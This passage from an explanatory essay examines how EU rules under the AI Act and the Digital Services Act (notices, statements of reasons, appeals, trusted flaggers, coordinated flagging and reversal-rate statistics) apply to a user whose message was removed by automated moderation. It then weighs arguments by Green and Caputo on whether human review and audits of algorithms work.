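It is also unclear whether Article 86 has any effect yet. Lawmakers didn't postpone it, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules classifying Annex III systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. A company could argue that no listed system is legally high-risk until then. The person asking could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that lawmakers didn't postpone it when they postponed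 the others.

Content moderation isn't on the Annex III list, so none of these three articles would help Tom even in 2028. Two lesser provisions apply to his site. Article 4, reworded in July 2026, requires companies to support AI literacy among staff who work with their systems, such as the employee who hears his appeal, but doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level. The new Article 4a lets companies use sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to find and correct certain biases in any AI system. It specifically mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as happens when a site's removals become its next training labels. Article 4a doesn't oblige Tom's site to check for these biases.

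### Notices, reasons and appeals

Tom's best chance is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services that carry other people's content. Reed Smith's *Bridging frameworks operationalizing the DSA while maintaining GDPR compliance* identifies Articles 16, 17, 20 and 23 as the notice-and-action provisions that overlap with privacy law.

The process often starts with a flag. Article 16 lets anyone report an item to a hosting company as illegal, and the company must handle the notice carefully and objectively. The company's form must make it easy for the sender to explain why the item is illegal, say where it is, give a name and email address, and confirm that they are acting in good faith. The gardening site's report button recorded far less. But Article 16 covers only illegal content, so a site can still accept one-click reports about breaches of its own rules.

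Under Article 17, a company that removes a message must generally give the person who posted it a statement of reasons. The company only has to answer some of Tom's questions in that statement.

| What Tom might ask | Must the statement answer? |
|---|---|
| Which law or site rule did I break, and how do I appeal? | Yes |
| Did software find my message or help decide? | Yes |
| Did a notice of illegal content prompt this? | Where relevant |
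| Who sent the notice? | Only if strictly necessary |
| What were the score and the cut-off? | Not specifically |
| Who labelled the training data, and under what instructions? | No |

Withholding the sender's name is often sensible, since a person who reports a violent ex-partner may fear retaliation. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, platforms should request only the data they need, be transparent when they share a notifier's identity, and have human oversight of the process, according to Morais Leitão's *EDPB issues Guidelines on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). A site could protect the sender and still disclose, for example, that the flag came from an account whose last 40 reports all failed.

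Article 20 requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make them by automated means alone. People who reported something the platform left up can complain too. Anyone still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute body outside the company, though its decisions aren't binding. The DSA doesn't require the employee to judge Tom's message without seeing the score, or the site to correct a training label after reversing a decision.

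### Trusted flaggers and coordinated reports

Under the DSA, a national regulator can name an organisation a trusted flagger if it has relevant expertise, is independent of the platforms and reports carefully. Platforms must deal with a trusted flagger's notices first but may still reject them. A hurried moderator could easily mistake this priority for proof, which would give a human judgement false authority even with no automation involved. The DSA partly addresses this by requiring trusted flaggers to publish yearly reports on their notices. A platform that receives a significant number of poor notices from a trusted flagger must also tell the regulator, which can investigate and withdraw the status.

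Ordinary flags are easier to abuse when several people flag together. In the earlier example, one flag multiplied the odds that a message was harmful by 4. If five people flag a message independently, the odds rise from 1:19 to 1,024:19, a probability of 98%, and the site could reasonably hide the message at once. If one annoyed gardener asks four friends to press the button, the site's counter still shows five flags, but together they are worth at most one, and the probability is at most 17%.

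Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to suspend, after a warning and for a reasonable time, the processing of notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. This works against one person who files 200 false notices but does little when 200 people file one each, because none of them does so frequently. The article covers notices of illegal content and formal complaints, so it may not apply to a campaign that uses only the button for reporting breaches of site rules.

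A site can look for other signs of a campaign, such as a burst of reports from accounts that rarely report anything, but genuine outrage at a vile post can look much the same. The site could let a burst of flags speed up a human check without letting it remove anything. That would remove much of the reason to organise a campaign, but some real threats would stay up longer. The site should also keep unverified flags out of its training labels, or the campaign will keep affecting scores long after the gardener's friends stop flagging posts.

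### What a reversal rate leaves out

The DSA also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. The reversal rate is not the error rate for all decisions, because people who appeal are not a random sample. If two sites each remove 100,000 messages, receive 2,000 appeals and correctly reverse 1,000 of the removals, both report a reversal rate of 50%, even though their error rates across all removals may differ.

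On the first site, 5,000 removals were wrong, a true error rate of 5%, and a fifth of the people affected appealed. On the second, 40,000 were wrong, a rate of 40%, but only one in 40 of the people affected appealed. The published figures don't show this difference. If the reversals are right, the figures show only that at least 1% of removals were wrong.

The number of appeals also depends on things unrelated to accuracy, such as how much a post mattered to its author, whether the notice gave them anything to dispute, and perhaps whether they think a machine or a person removed it. Reversals can rise because the review of appeals has improved. If a site starts showing its appeals staff the whole thread, its reversal rate might rise from 30% to 50% even though its original removals are as accurate as before.

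To estimate the error rate, the site would have to choose removals at random, whether or not anyone had appealed, and give them to reviewers who can see the thread but not the score. If the true error rate were 10%, a sample of 1,000 removals would give an estimate within about two percentage points of it. To find out how many threats it had missed, the site would also need a sample of messages it left up. Mondaq reports the EDPB's warning that even a small error rate can affect tens of thousands of users on very large platforms and search engines.

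### Whether a right to human review helps

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. Green argues that the policies can therefore do more harm than good, because they legitimise faulty algorithms, create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He would instead make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would review and approve this justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

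The experiments in which people missed a machine's mistakes support much of the first part of his argument. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, but it fits the finding by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues that even a barely attentive human reviewer made algorithmic rulings seem as fair as a judge's.

A routine overseer often has only the information the machine had, but an appeal can add to it. Tom can tell the reviewer that he had just lost a board game to his sister, which gives the reviewer a specific reason to disagree with the score. Appeals also direct reviewers' limited time to cases where somebody says there was a mistake.

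The credit cases show that individual rights can bring results, but slowly. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018 and got her ruling in December 2023, by which time SCHUFA said it had erased the disputed score. She may have gained little herself, but the Court's interpretation binds national courts across the EU on the same issue. Few people would spend five years contesting the deletion of a joke, so mistakes that do each person little harm can go uncorrected even where the law favors that person.

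*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a similar problem in US federal agencies. Caputo accepts that nobody can properly contest an official action they can't understand or attribute to anyone. But he argues that courts have increasingly checked whether agencies followed the right procedure instead of whether they were right, and that the procedures have themselves become a burden. For example, changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

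For agencies that use AI, Caputo proposes a dossier on each system that covers its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against fixed standards. One audit can serve many decisions, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases. Auditors of Tom's site might find that reviewers had labelled thousands of messages without seeing the threads they came from. A thousand separate appeals could each correct one such error without anyone noticing the pattern. The auditors would find it only if they examined the labelling as well as the finished model, and Caputo's list doesn't explicitly mention labels.

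But an audit can't replace Tom's appeal. If it found that 95% of removals were correct, he still wouldn't know whether his was one of the other 5%.
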